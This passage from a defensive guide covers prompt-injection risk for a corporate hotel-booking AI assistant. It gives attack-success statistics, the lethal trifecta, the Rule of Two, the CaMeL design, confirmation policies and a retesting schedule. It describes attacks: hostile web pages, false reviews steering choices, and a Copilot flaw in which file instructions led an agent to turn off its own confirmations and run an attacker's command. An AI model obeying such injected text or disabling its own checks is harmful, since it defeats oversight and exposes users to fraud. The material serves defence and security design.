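Claude Opus 5's true rate may be higher than the 0% measured. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, a true rate of up to about 2.3% (3 ÷ 129) would still be plausible, and an agent in daily use will meet situations the test didn't include.

### A small chance, many times over

A low success rate per attempt offers little comfort if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

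P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The chance of harm calculated earlier was 6 in 1,000 for each booking that a fraudster targets. Over 100 such bookings, the chance of at least one loss would be about 45%.

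Real attempts are rarely independent. A fraudster who sends the same email to 100 employees is mostly repeating one attempt, because text that one copy of the assistant ignores will probably fail with the others too. An average can also hide large differences between tasks. If attacks always work on one type of booking in 100 and never on the rest, the average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on a safe type will all fail.

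VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have passed 98% by the 20th attempt, so some of the test situations must have been far harder to break than others.

The formula can also be too optimistic. An attacker who gets feedback learns from each failure, so later attempts may do better than the first. In Gray Swan's contest, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts for every model, and several models had a burst of successful attacks that may have begun when someone found a technique that worked. Alarms and account blocks make later attempts less likely to succeed, if somebody acts on them. A tester should therefore measure the success rate after different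 numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, instead of calculating the later rates from the first.

### Assuming that some injections will succeed

In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Models have become much harder to fool since then, and Claude Opus 5 resisted every browser attack in Anthropic's test, but a company still needs to plan for failure. Attackers choose the cases in which a model fails, so its average resistance is a poor guide to what they can achieve. A company also can't verify near-perfect resistance on its own system without a very large test. Willison points out that catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security, where an attacker needs only one success.

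Companies accept some fraud, and they can afford to when each loss is small. If 6 in every 1,000 targeted bookings have a harmful outcome, a company card with a £10,000 limit exposes the company to an average loss of up to £60 per targeted booking. A card that the bank limits to £450, enough for three nights at the policy's cap, reduces this to £2.70. The bank's limit is just as effective against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

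### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The most dangerous combination for an agent is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents thefts like EchoLeak. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode mainly restricts the agent's ability to send data out.

The combination is easy to create by accident. A user may connect a mail tool, a file tool and a browser, each of which seems reasonable alone. A single tool can also provide the whole combination. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read bug reports from the public, open private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

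The trifecta is about stolen data, so it doesn't cover a hijacked agent that deletes files or pays the wrong hotel. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in 2025, adds these by widening the third item. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the following:

- untrusted input
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- the ability to change something or communicate with the outside

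If a task needs all three, a person should supervise it, or the company should have another reliable way to check the agent's actions.

This is a good first test for a design because anyone can apply it in a few minutes. But having only two of the three doesn't make an agent safe. An assistant with no private data could still follow malicious instructions on a web page and post something damaging in the company's name. Memory also makes the test harder to apply to a single session, because a note saved earlier can bring untrusted input into a session that appears to have none.

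### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL goes further by preventing untrusted text from changing what the agent sets out to do. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For a hotel booking, it would work roughly like this:

1. One model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program: search for hotels in Leeds, extract each price, pick the best hotel under £150, and request payment.
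2. Special software runs the program line by line.
3. When a line needs information from a web page, a second model reads the page and returns a value, such as a price. The second model has no tools.
4. The software records where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks those origins against the company's rules, for example that a payee must come from the supplier register.

A hostile page can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never receives the page. Security therefore depends on the software and its rules. The second model has no means of sending email, even if an injection gets it to try.

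On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It is also hard to add to an existing product because, as Kashyap and colleagues explain, a developer has to rebuild the part of the agent that calls tools. When a rule blocks an action, CaMeL asks the user to confirm the action instead of finding another way to do the task, so badly chosen rules could produce many requests.

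CaMeL doesn't check whether the values are true. Suppose the employee asks for the quietest hotel under £150, and a rival hotel has posted false reviews complaining of noise at the quietest one. The second model reads the reviews and gives that hotel a low score for quietness. The program then runs as written and picks the rival. Every value has the correct origin label, and if the rival is in the supplier register, the payment breaks no rule. A company using CaMeL would still need to compare sources or have a person check the choice.

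### Approval from the employee

Many designs rely on the agent asking the user before it does anything serious. The agent's instructions can include a written confirmation policy that sets out when to ask, and OpenAI measured how much this helps in workplace tasks with confusing instructions and permissions. The tasks were deliberately difficult, but each had a safe solution. With the policy, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. It made no real difference to how often GPT-6 Astra leaked data (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

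A policy that the agent asks for confirmation is worth having, but a model will sometimes fail to ask, so the company's software should require confirmation for payments. The agent must also be unable to change that software's settings. A 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot let instructions in a file make the agent edit a settings file to turn off its own confirmations and then run the attacker's command.

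The approval screen should take the payee, amount and web address directly from the pending payment. If the assistant writes the description, a hijacked assistant can describe a different payment.

### What the hotel assistant may do

The table combines the reading limits, trust tiers and actions for each kind of task. Tier 3 covers records with a few known editors, and tier 1 covers text from strangers or unknown sources.

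| Task | What it may read | Tiers | What it may do alone | What needs approval or is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check an invitation against the travel policy | The two attachments | 3 and 1 | Answer, naming its source | Software blocks browsing, sending and paying |
| Sort new mail | The inbox | 1 | Label messages and summarise them for the employee | Software blocks links, outside images, replies, payments and new memories |
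| Compare hotels | Any relevant site, but no company files or signed-in accounts | 1 | Recommend hotels, naming its sources | Software blocks forms and new memories, and passes on only a hotel's name, web address and price |
| Book a hotel in the supplier register | The policy, the register and that hotel's site | 3 for the payee, 1 for the site | Pay up to £450 to the registered account, once the employee has chosen the hotel | The employee approves any change of price; software blocks any other account |
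| Book a hotel outside the register | The policy and that hotel's site | 3 and 1 | Prepare the booking | The employee approves the web address, payee and amount |
| Recall old notes | Notes with a recorded source | The lowest tier among a note's sources | Use preferences the employee has confirmed | Software blocks payment details that come from notes |

Both kinds of booking involve all three items in the Rule of Two, because the assistant reads a hotel's site, holds a company card and spends money. For a registered hotel, the software checks the account and amount instead of a person. A new hotel has no trusted record to check against, so the employee has to approve the payment. A cautious company might ask for approval in both cases during the first few months and see how often employees find a mistake.

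The hotel comparison remains the weakest row because a seller or a false review can still influence it. The company can accept this weakness because the likely loss is a mediocre stay at a price within policy. It should not accept the same weakness in an agent that recommends medicines or suppliers of safety equipment.

### When to test again

Vendors change models and features without being asked. Some changes call for only part of the testing:

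| Sign | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, or new standing instructions | The attack test and the harmless bookings |
| New search software, a new embedding model or a large new collection | The marked-document test |
| A new connector, tool or ability | The writer count, the check for ways to send data out, and the attack test |
| A change in what the assistant saves | The memory tests, including deletion |
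| A published attack on a similar product | That attack, adapted to this assistant |
| Employees approving nearly every request within seconds | A trial with some deliberately wrong payees on a dummy system |
| A payment, message or memory that nobody can explain | Everything, with payments switched off until the cause is known |

After an update, testers should rerun each previously successful attack several times. In Gray Swan's contest, attacks that had beaten a model once often failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model, so one failed rerun doesn't show that the update fixed the problem.
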